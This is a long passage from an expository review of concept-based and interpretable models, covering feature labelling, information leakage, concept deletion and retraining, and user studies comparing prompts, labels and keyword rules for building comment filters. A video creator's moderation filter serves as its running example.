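In one demonstration, an expert searched for "plant" and found a feature labelled as references to plants and plant-related topics, but it also responded strongly to a passage about a factory. The feature seems to track the word "plant" as well as vegetation, so someone who used it to filter posts about gardening would also catch posts about car plants.

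In another example, an expert searched for "superhero" and found a feature with a matching label that responded to names like Superman and Batman. A nearby feature responded to the same names and seemed to be about heroic films. When the expert tried other names, the nearby feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it appears to detect characters from entertainment franchises. Someone who had tried only Superman and Batman could reasonably have labelled it "superhero" and wrongly expected it to respond to Hercules but not to Harry Potter.

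ConceptViz helps people find such errors by marking passages that activate a feature strongly but don't fit its label, and it lets them type in their own tests. But its search compares the user's words with the labels, so a badly labelled feature may never appear in the results. The 12 people in the user study were computer science students who had all taken part in language-model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. They received 20 minutes of training and gave every part of the tool an average rating above 4 out of 5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might face difficulties these students did not.

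The choice of examples can change a label completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of an image-recognition network twice, each time with a different collection of pictures in which people had marked the objects. Sixty units received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

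They also questioned whether networks use the concepts in such explanations at all. One method explained the category "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. But when the researchers trained simple detectors on a network's internal numbers, all five objects were harder to detect than bathrooms, so it seems unlikely that the network recognises bathrooms through these objects. They probably just tend to appear in the same pictures as whatever it does use.

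### New words for machine concepts

If a feature responds to Superman and Harry Potter but not to Hercules, "superhero" is a misleading name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent new words in such cases, because a familiar word leads us to assume that the machine's concept matches ours. Their example is a unit that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether reviews were positive. An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that what the unit tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has studied.

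The three researchers accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be enough to convey a concept, but argue that people need short names in order to combine ideas, as "house" lets us form "houseboat" and "courthouse". In response to the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve, they say they expect the concepts to diverge once machines surpass people. They cite a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that human players still can't fully explain.

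Their method can also teach a model a person's concept. It adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent this word, using pairs of responses in which one shows the concept and the other doesn't. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves as before when nobody uses the word. In one experiment, none of the answers from Google's Gemma met the required length when an ordinary request asked for a long answer, but many more did when the request contained the new word.

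In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models what newly trained words meant. They had trained one word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, and when they asked for synonyms, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so even an ordinary word can have a meaning for models that people don't share.

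The same experiments partly support the objection that descriptions are enough. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, the researchers replaced the new word with the model's own longer description of it. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way to the target, and the descriptions moved it 83%. However, people had chosen all seven concepts and could already name them, so the results don't show whether a description would work as well for a concept that only a machine has.

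The effort required of the creator depends on whose concept it is. If the concept is her own, such as sneers she can recognise but not define, she can name it whatever she likes and has nothing new to learn, but she would need examples to teach it to the model. The follow-up used 2,100 training examples for each simple concept, all written by a strong language model, which would have no information about her taste.

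A machine's concept would take the creator more effort, because she would have to learn from cases what the new word covers before she could decide how much weight to give it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a new word should refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands. Their main evidence that people can learn machine concepts is a study in which four chess grandmasters learned some from the chess program AlphaZero. All four had won world titles, so they were unusually well prepared. If the creator's filter had a factor called "blorp", she might reasonably prefer a roughly accurate name that she understands at once, with two or three cases beside it to show where the name is wrong.

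### How many concepts people can handle

The creator has to read and check every concept she adds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people cope with different numbers of concepts. They recruited 125 online workers who knew little about machine learning. One group saw example images for each of four categories, such as "bedroom". The others received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and ticked those they could see in a picture. The system then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each category to find the highest total.

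| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | n/a |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts as the list grew, and spent less time on each one. In the bottom row, concepts seem to have helped little more than examples did. Even the gap of about five points could be due to chance, because each group had about 30 people and individuals differed widely.

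The errors in that row may also partly reflect disagreement about what the concepts mean, for example about whether a stool is a chair, though some were surely carelessness. The researchers used only pictures for which the dataset's concept labels led to the right category, so anyone whose ticks matched those labels would have scored 100%. With eight concepts, people's ticks led to the wrong category for 35% of the pictures. A user and a model could easily disagree more about sarcasm, which is harder to define than furniture.

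Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That was the longest list in the ticking task, but the results showed no threshold there, and people had already begun to miss more concepts at 16. The limit rests partly on a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of people chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

The model scores the concepts for each comment, so the creator doesn't have to tick them all herself. But if she checks each concept on 20 comments, she has to make 160 judgments for 8 concepts and 640 for 32. At the speed of the eight-concept group, that would take about 6 minutes for 8 concepts and 23 minutes for 32. She would have to repeat the check whenever the model behind the scores changed.

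## Whether editing the representation changes the model as intended

Once the video creator has checked what her concepts mean, she can edit the model. An edit succeeds if it changes only the decisions she meant to change. If the model uses a weighted sum, she can calculate how deleting a concept changes any comment's total. But another concept's score may carry some of the same information, which would remain in the model after the deletion.

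### How a deleted factor can survive

Suppose a tool fits the weights to the creator's old labels and gives "written in Scots" a weight of +0.1, because she happened to remove more comments in Scots than in standard English. She doesn't want dialect to count, so she deletes the concept. The other weights stay at +0.6 for insult, +0.9 for threat and −0.4 for joke, and the filter still removes comments at 0.5 or more. However, the model that scores jokes often misses them when they are in Scots. The same teasing insult then gets very different totals in the two dialects:

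| Comment | Insult | Joke | Scots | Total before | Total after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go and boil your head" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "Away an bile yer heid" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The filter removes the Scots version both before and after the edit. The edit reduces the difference between the two totals only from 0.42 to 0.32, so about three-quarters of the effect of dialect remains, now labelled "joke".

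This is leakage: the joke score carries information about dialect into the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage between concepts with a comparison that, for this filter, reads

I(joke score; dialect) > I(real joke; dialect)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If people joke equally often in both dialects, knowing that a comment really is a joke reveals nothing about its dialect, but the joke score does. A score can also reveal more about the final decision than the real concept would, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls task leakage.

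*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* attributed the problem to joint training, which rewards a concept score for carrying any information that helps the final decision. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when developers trained the concept scores first, without reference to the final task. Their first network scored handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network used only those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time. It should have been right only half the time, because the images contained no 4s or 5s and the true answer to both questions was always no.

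Graded scores make this possible. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the 9 can get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than the 0, even though both scores are low. The second network learned to use such differences.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with three independent yes-or-no factors, where the answer was yes if at least two of them held. They jointly trained a concept model with concepts for only two of the factors. A standard network given the true values of those two factors reached an AUROC of 0.875, but the concept model reached 0.999 because its two scores also contained information about the third factor. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this kind of surplus accuracy.

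### What newer designs do about leakage

Some models round every concept score to yes or no before the aggregator uses it, which removes the small differences that revealed the odd digits. Rounding wouldn't help the creator, since her joke scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would become 1 and 0. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about the data.

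Concept embedding models represent each concept with many numbers, which can improve accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these representations tend to amplify leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a hierarchy of smaller decisions, each with its own few concepts, so a prediction depends only on the concepts along its path through the hierarchy.

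A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that edits will work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on leakage, the extra information their concept scores carry about the final label. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so editing one of its concepts would presumably do very little.

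Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles if it can use only the concepts on its list. On this view, some leakage is benign as long as correcting the concepts still improves the model's decisions. Developers can encourage this by also training the model to decide well when someone has corrected every concept.

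This defence works better for correcting individual cases than for editing the model. If the creator corrects the Scots comment's joke score from 0.1 to 0.9, the comment's total falls to 0.24 and it stays up, as it should. Her filter passes that test, but it still treats Scots speakers worse after she deletes dialect from it.

Correcting only some of a model's errors can also make its decision worse. Suppose a comment should score 0.4 for insult and 0 for joke, but the model gives it 0.9 and 0.8. The two errors nearly cancel, so the total is 0.22 instead of 0.24, and the filter correctly keeps the comment. If the creator corrects only the joke score, the total rises to 0.54 and the filter wrongly removes the comment.

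In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting some of a model's concepts increases its error on photographs of birds. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Each model also had a side channel for information outside the concepts. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for any correction that increased the error lowered this figure to 51.4%. The increases were mostly small, and the penalty made them smaller. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the task.

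### What people achieve by deleting concepts

The best test of people's model edits comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose post-hoc models add concepts to an existing network. In each of their nine scenarios, a model had to sort pictures into five classes, one of which appeared with a misleading cue in the training data. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test pictures did not. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed any that might stop the model from working well in the real world. The study targeted machine-learning practitioners and researchers, and 30 volunteers took part.

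| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | n/a |
| Deleting as many of the ten at random | 60.4% | −1.6 |
| Deleting the concepts that people chose | 71.9% | +9.9 |
| Deleting the concepts that helped most on the test pictures | 74.0% | +12.0 |
| Retraining on pictures from the new setting | 82.4% | +20.4 |

People spent an average of 34 seconds on each scenario and removed between three and four concepts. Their deletions achieved about 80% of the gain from automatic deletion, which needed labelled pictures from the new setting to choose concepts. People needed only general knowledge, such as that a cat is not part of a keyboard. When such pictures were available, retraining did much better than any deletion.

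Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average across scenarios, but only eight improved them in every scenario. The benefit also varied between scenarios. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 79%, while accuracy on televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces in training, rose only from 42% to 46%.

In one scenario, every bed in the training pictures appeared with a dog. Edits raised accuracy on beds from 72.0% to 83.0%, and overall accuracy from 86.0% to 87.8%. With 50 test pictures per class, the model classified about 5.5 more pictures of beds correctly but only about 4.5 more overall, so it got about one more of the 200 pictures in the other four classes wrong.

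Some of the models had a second predictor that bypasses the concepts. Participants' edits improved these models by 9.4 points, almost as much as they improved the models without one. But in a separate experiment, the researchers knew which concept was misleading and deleted it themselves. This improved models without the second predictor by 9.3 points and models with it by less than 6. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the second predictor still held information about the deleted concept.

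Those gains also depended on scaling up the affected class's remaining weights. Without this step, deleting the misleading concept from the simpler models added only 2.9 points, because a class that loses a large positive weight is at a disadvantage against the others. Similarly, if the creator deletes "insult", she lowers the total of every insulting comment, and 0.5 may no longer be a sensible threshold for removing comments.

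### Why deletion may need retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept is sometimes not enough. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the deleted one, as in the Scots example. The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it never learned to use better ones.

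Ordinary retraining can undo the edit. The creator's labels still show that she removed more comments in Scots, so if her tool refits the filter to the same labels, it can reproduce that pattern through another weight. For example, the weight on jokes could change from −0.4 to −0.5. The two versions of the boiled-head comment would then total 0.15 and 0.55, a difference of 0.40, close to the original 0.42.

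Enouen and Galhotra saw something similar in a model that sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most training pictures showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. Users deleted background concepts, but the model relearned the backgrounds through other concepts. Its most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake" before the deletion, and "water" after retraining. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest".

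Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to prevent this. It first scores every training picture on them. It then gives each picture a weight, so that the deleted concepts no longer predict the answer. Suppose the training data contain 100 pictures, with 50 of each kind of bird:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45 pictures, weight 0.56 each | 5 pictures, weight 5 each |
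| Landbirds | 5 pictures, weight 5 each | 45 pictures, weight 0.56 each |

If someone shuffled the bird labels among the pictures, each cell would contain about 25. The weight is this number divided by the actual one, so every cell now counts as 25 pictures, and the background reveals nothing about the bird. Real concept scores are graded and don't fall into four neat cells, so CBDebug trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If p is the classifier's estimate that a pair is shuffled, the weight is

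p ÷ (1 − p)

For a waterbird on land, p is 25 ÷ 30, which again gives a weight of 5.

Finally, CBDebug alters some of the low-weight pictures. It might blend a picture of a waterbird on a lake with one of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird". The model then trains on the altered and weighted pictures.

Six computer science graduate students marked misleading concepts in two kinds of model, one that represents concepts as words and one that represents them as typical image patches. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst combination of animal and background.

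| | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone made both word-based models worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because those models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for the patch-based models, so deleting a concept left few others to make up for it. The creator's filter has three concepts, so she should be especially careful about deleting one.

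Results for word-based models varied widely between sessions. On birds, the standard deviation for CBDebug was 16 points. Students also often disagreed about which words were misleading, although they had all received the same instructions. Their average agreement was 51.4% for birds and 44.8% for cats and dogs, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for image patches.

Retraining can also lower a model's average accuracy. In another test, GPT-3.5 replaced the students and marked misleading concepts in a model that classified hair colour. CBDebug raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3%, but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

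Retraining this way would give more weight to the Scots comments the creator kept, until dialect no longer predicted her labels. Her tool would still need the Scots score for this, even though the filter no longer used it. Refitting the filter should then not increase the weight on jokes. But retraining would not help the scoring model recognise jokes in Scots, so she would still have to improve that concept with examples or a better definition.

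### A faster substitute for retraining

Retraining a large model can take hours, which is a problem for anyone who wants to try several edits. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the retrained model using influence functions, which calculate how much a model's settings would change if one part of its training data changed.

The idea is easiest to see in a model with a single setting, the average of ten numbers. Suppose the average is 5 and someone wants to remove a 14. The influence estimate is

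new average ≈ old average + (old average − removed number) ÷ 10 = 5 + (5 − 14) ÷ 10 = 4.1

The exact answer is 36 ÷ 9 = 4.0. For a neural network, the slope of the error on the removed data replaces the difference in brackets, and a table describing how the total error curves as the settings change replaces the 10. Because the concept scores feed into the final decision, Hu and colleagues first update the part that scores concepts, then the aggregator.

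The method can remove a concept, remove training cases or correct concept labels in the training data. If the creator keeps correcting the same mistake by hand, the method could change the scoring model so that she doesn't have to correct that mistake in new comments.

Hu and colleagues removed a randomly chosen concept from a model that grades knee x-rays, both by fully retraining the model and by estimating the result of retraining. Retraining took 259 minutes and gave an F1 of 0.845, while the estimate took 2.4 minutes and gave 0.840. They say their method takes 22 to 30% as long as retraining, but in their own results it took less than 1%. A similar F1 doesn't mean the two models make the same decisions, and no users took part in these tests. Because the method approximates ordinary retraining, it could also reproduce the problem that Enouen and Galhotra found, in which a model relearns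 the deleted factor through other concepts.

### When people correct individual cases

Most experiments on case corrections use the true concept values from a dataset. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. They saw the model's diagnosis and its concept scores, and could change any score with a slider to see whether the diagnosis changed.

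In the second part, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played one game of blackjack alone and 14 with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Half of the participants could correct these concepts.

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the model's help | 120 images | 1,456 games |
| People who made corrections | 7 of 12 | 23 of the 52 who could |
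| Corrections | 93 | 243 |
| Corrections that changed the model's decision | 14 (15%) | 29 (12%) |
| Corrections that people largely reversed | 11 | 60 |

These low percentages don't mean that most corrections failed, because Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the dermatology corrections and 160 of the blackjack ones as adjustments, where people seemed unsure of a concept or were exploring how it affected the model. But even when people made the concept scores more accurate, the model's decisions usually didn't improve. The researchers suggest that the models weighed the concepts differently from people. Some errors may also have cancelled each other out until people corrected only some of them.

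The dermatologists were right on 78.3% of the images, while the model alone was right on 70%. The study didn't measure the dermatologists' accuracy without the model, so it can't show that the model helped them. Those who made corrections scored 78.6% and those who didn't scored 78.0%, which is no real difference.

Blackjack players chose the best move 74.4% of the time without the model and 83.6% with it. Some of this gain could come from practice, because they always played without the model first. One version of the model was right on 98.9% of test hands. Its users chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only its suggested moves and 91.0% when they also saw its concepts, so they would have done better to follow every suggestion.

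Corrections looked more useful with a weaker version of the model, which was right on 81.3% of test hands. People who corrected this model's concepts scored between 84.3% and 86.6%, depending on what else they saw. However, they had chosen to make corrections, so they may already have been more careful players. Across both versions, seeing the concepts improved people's play by a statistically significant amount, but making corrections did not. After making corrections, people agreed with the model more often, even where this didn't improve their play.

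### Corrections by people who are unsure

A person may not know the right value for a concept. Suppose the creator thinks there is a 60% chance that the goldfish comment is a joke, and enters 0.6. With her three original weights, the total is 0.17 if it certainly is a joke and 0.57 if it certainly isn't. Entering 0.6 gives

0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.33

so a weighted sum takes the average of the two possibilities in proportion to her belief. A neural network that has trained only on definite yes-or-no values has no such guarantee, because it has never had to handle a 0.6.

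In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested networks of this kind on chest x-rays, handwritten digits and birds. Corrections helped much less when they were uncertain. Training with uncertain concept labels helped, but too much uncertainty was harmful. In an older dataset, people had rated how sure they were of their labels as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the results could change dramatically depending on the percentage the researchers substituted for "probably".

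Collins and colleagues then asked 89 people to each rate two birds, giving a percentage for each of 28 features. People tended to underestimate the probability of unlikely features and overestimate that of likely ones, perhaps because they rounded to 0 and 100 to save effort. Models trained on the coarser labels handled these answers better than models trained on definite ones, but some corrections still turned right decisions into wrong ones.

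If the creator doesn't know what score to give, entering 0.5 still changes the total. For example, if the model's joke score was 0.9, entering 0.5 raises the total by 0.16. A tool should therefore let her say that she doesn't know, and then leave the model's score unchanged.

### How a user can check an edit

A person who edits a short decision tree can work out which cases the change could affect. Rewording a prompt is less predictable, because it can change the model's behaviour on points that the new wording doesn't cover. Concept models fall in between, because the user can calculate the effect of a new weight but has to test for leakage in the scores.

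The creator can start by writing down what she expects the edit to do and collecting comments to test it. For the deletion of "Scots", she needs friendly teasing in Scots that she wants to keep, and abuse in both dialects that the filter should go on removing. She also needs pairs of comments that have the same meaning but differ in dialect. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

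| Test cases | Before | After | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 friendly comments in Scots | 8 removed | 7 removed | 0 removed |
| 10 pairs with the same meaning | 6 pairs treated differently | 5 pairs treated differently | 0 pairs |
| 20 abusive comments in both dialects | 19 removed | 19 removed | No fewer removed |

The edit has barely helped, though it has done no harm. The pairs are the most useful test because they show that dialect still affects the model's decisions even though no concept mentions it. She should set some test cases aside until she has finished editing, to guard against overfitting.

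Test cases cover only problems she has thought of. To find others, the tool can run the old and new filters on her last 1,000 comments and list the comments whose verdicts changed. If there are 30, she can read them in a few minutes. When she deleted "joke" to get rid of the goldfish comment, this list would have shown her that the fan's affectionate death threat had gone too. Promptimizer offers a similar preview for changes to a prompt.

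A short list can also be a bad sign. Deleting "Scots" changes a verdict only if a Scots comment's total was at least 0.5 and less than 0.6. If the creator expected dozens of comments to reappear and the list contains four, some other concept is probably keeping the rest hidden. The list doesn't show which one, but she can compare the concept scores within her pairs and see that only the joke score differs much.

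She also needs to be able to undo the edit. Blackjack players largely reversed a quarter of their corrections, so people evidently use reversals to explore as well as to fix mistakes. With a weighted sum, the tool only has to restore the old concepts, weights and threshold. After retraining, the tool needs a saved copy of the whole model, because adding the deleted concept back and training again may produce a different model. If the scores come from a company's language model that has since changed, restoring the old weights won't bring back the old filter. The tool should also hide comments instead of deleting them, so that undoing the edit brings them back.

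## Which form lets untrained people build and improve a model

The video creator can't edit a filter until she has one, and she may give up before then. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of which form lets an untrained person build a working filter. Their 37 participants used the labelling, rule and prompt tools in random order, with five minutes to try each one before the 15 minutes of building.

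The comments, including the 100 that each participant labelled beforehand as a test, came from three gun control videos on The Young Turks, a left-leaning news channel. Participants wanted different things from their filters, and on half of the comments, no more than 75% of them agreed about whether to remove the comment. The researchers saved a copy of each filter every 30 seconds to see how quickly each form improved.

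### Prompts caught more and wrongly removed more

The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

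Prompts had the best F1 because their recall was by far the highest. But a filter that catches many more unwanted comments without becoming more accurate must also remove more comments that its owner wanted to keep. The next table shows invented counts for someone who wants to remove 35 out of 100 comments. The counts roughly reproduce the differences between prompts and rules.

| | Keyword rules | Prompt |
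|---|---|---|
| Unwanted comments removed (of 35) | 14 | 22 |
| Wanted comments removed (of 65) | 10 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Precision | 58% | 55% |
| Recall | 40% | 63% |
| F1 | 47% | 59% |

Compared with the rules, the prompt here removes eight more comments that the creator can't stand, but also eight more that she would have kept. Some participants would have welcomed this, including one who said that losing a harmless post mattered far less than seeing something they really didn't want to see. Another wanted to keep reading even infuriating comments to avoid an echo chamber, and would have been better off with the rules. The prompt scores higher on F1 because F1 doesn't count the comments that a filter correctly keeps.

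Prompts were also quick, reaching on average 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. After that, participants changed their prompts less and less, but with the other tools they kept labelling comments and adding keywords. The prompts' lead over rules in F1 shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.133 at ten and 0.105 at the end. With another hour, the rules might have caught up, or the limits of keywords might have prevented it.

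Precision was hard to improve with any of the three forms. With rules, it fell during the first five minutes and then stayed level. With prompts, it rose slightly for two minutes, dipped and levelled off. With labels, it rose quickly but started so low that it never reached the precision of rules. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the ones they had, because they found narrowing more demanding. For example, the creator can add "Also remove spam" in a few seconds, but explaining which sneers she finds funny takes much longer.

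Those who did try to refine their prompts often failed. One participant could not get the language model to distinguish mild attacks, such as calling someone a fool, from seriously harmful ones. Another could not teach it to tell threats from comments that merely contain "shoot" or "kill", which are common under videos about guns. A third found that their filter had removed "Jessica is the best", and could only guess that a line about harmful descriptions was responsible.

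### When each form felt easiest

Participants found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about comments but no definition. They rated it significantly less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other two forms. One participant said repeatedly checking and fixing a prompt was almost more tiring than labelling.

But labelling requires a lot of reading. Participants reviewed an average of 133 comments with the labelling tool and 127 with the rule tool, but only 53 with the prompt tool. That is a burden for someone who wants a filter because the comments upset her. Labelling also annoyed people who already knew what they wanted. One of them asked why they had to make so many small decisions when they could have just stated their preferences.

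Participants found prompts easiest for general preferences, such as removing hate speech. One estimated that a rule might need 1,000 words where a prompt needed ten, because the language model could work out the rest. Prompts can also express how two things are related. A participant who wanted to remove attacks on organisations wrote a rule that required one word from a list of insults and one from a list of organisations. That rule would also remove "Only an idiot would sue the NRA", which doesn't attack the NRA.

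Participants found rules easiest for a specific topic or event. One said that if a bombing had affected them personally, they would make a short list of words and block every comment that contained them. A prompt about the bombing might also remove comments about similar events, while the list blocks only comments containing those words. Another participant said prompts caught more but still preferred rules because they knew what went into them.

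When participants ranked the three tools for real-life use, none ranked significantly higher than the others. Many people were therefore willing to accept a lower F1 in return for less effort or more control.

### Why people put examples and word lists into prompts

Several participants wrote prompts that looked like rules, such as an instruction to remove texts that call people "stupid, dumb, idiots". They hoped the language model would still catch misspellings but would not extend the instruction to other kinds of rudeness. Others pasted in comments as examples because they could not describe what was wrong with them, and four people included more than five. The examples didn't always help, and one participant complained that the filter failed to remove a comment they had copied into the prompt as an example.

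The prompt tool encouraged part of this behaviour. It had boxes for examples to remove and examples to keep, because earlier research had shown that examples improve a language model's results. The researchers tried to restrict each tool to a single form, but the prompt tool tested descriptions and examples together. Later tools combine the two deliberately. BYOC, for example, turns labels into written descriptions.

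### What else differed between the tools

Each form used a different algorithm. The labels trained a naive Bayes classifier, the keywords were matched literally, and the prompts went to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Part of the prompts' lead therefore comes from what GPT-4 had already learned about insults, whereas the classifier learned about them only from one person's labels. A language model can also learn from labelled comments, so the gap between labels and prompts could be much smaller if both used the same model.

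The tools also differed in smaller ways. People who wrote rules or prompts could see their filter's current verdicts on sample comments, but people who labelled comments could not, because pilot testers had found the verdicts confusing. The 15 minutes also excluded time spent waiting for GPT-4 or for the labelling tool to choose new comments, and a casual user would notice those waits.

A newer language model would probably raise the prompts' scores but not those of literal keyword rules. It is less clear whether a newer model would help people get past the five-minute plateau, since they would still have to state their more unusual preferences.

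The participants were students at two American universities, all but four of them undergraduates. Only 14 of the 37 used generative AI at least every few weeks, so a similar group today would probably have had more practice. The comments were all in English and about politics, and the researchers chose them so that nearly half were toxic according to an automatic score. In an ordinary comment section with less abuse, wrongly removed comments would make up a larger share of everything a filter removes.

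Wang and colleagues tested one long, supervised session, although people mostly use social media in short sessions. The experiment shows which filter is best after 15 minutes, but not which form people would return to the following week, after the filter's first mistakes have annoyed them.

### No test yet of concepts against prompts

None of the 37 participants built a filter from weighted concepts. We found no later study in which some untrained people build a model from concepts and others do the same job with prompts or labels, although research on recommender systems or preference elicitation may include one. The model sketching study recruited machine-learning practitioners, and the policy maps study recruited AI safety specialists. Wang and colleagues tested Promptimizer with ordinary social media users, but compared it only with another way of revising prompts.

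In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart by features such as breast colour. Those who saw only the model's suggested species were no more accurate than those who had no help. People who could see and change the model's concepts did better than both groups. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they could often tell which were wrong but left most of the errors in place. As in the experiments by Furby and colleagues, however, they were using a finished model whose concepts someone else had chosen, not building one.

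*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) has people express their own preferences and compares ordinary prompting with prompting plus on-screen controls. But its 12 participants used language models every day, and they were generating text rather than building a model that makes decisions.

The most useful evidence comes from a much larger study, *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 400 people to design a feed for the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of what they wanted to see, without help. In half of the study's conditions, a language model then interviewed participants about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it and which qualities made a post better or worse. It also raised cases they had not thought of, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light-hearted jokes. The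 other participants received similar instructions but had to improve their descriptions on their own.

Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first, and 23% were neutral. Without the interview, people were almost evenly split between their first and second feeds, so the improvement came from the interview questions rather than from a second attempt alone. The questions helped most when someone's first description had left out preferences specific to them. Popowski and colleagues found no significant increase in mental effort or frustration.

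In the interview, people name factors, which is also the first step in building a concept model. But the interview produces a written description that a language model applies, so people could not see or change any weights. The study supports helping people name what matters to them. It does not show whether a list of weighted concepts or a longer prompt would then work better for them.

To settle that, researchers could repeat the 37-person experiment with a concept tool as the fourth tool, using the same language model for every form that needs one. The model would score the concepts, and an algorithm would fit the weights to a few labels. Besides using the test comments, researchers would need to ask participants to make a specific change, such as keeping sneers from fans, and to predict what their filter would do with new comments. The concept tool's main problem would probably be time.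 The practitioners who tried model sketching had about half an hour, twice as long as Wang and colleagues allowed, and they already knew what a weight was.

### When telling works better than showing

A person who writes a prompt tells the model what to do, and a person who labels comments shows it. *Show or tell?*, a psychology study by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), compared these two ways of teaching between people. Pairs of strangers played a game as teacher and learner. The learner moved around a screen and collected coloured shapes, each worth +1 or −1, but only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

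The values followed a rule about colour, shape and filling. In the simplest version, one feature determined the value; for example, all blue objects were worth +1. In a harder version, filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good and the rest were bad. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

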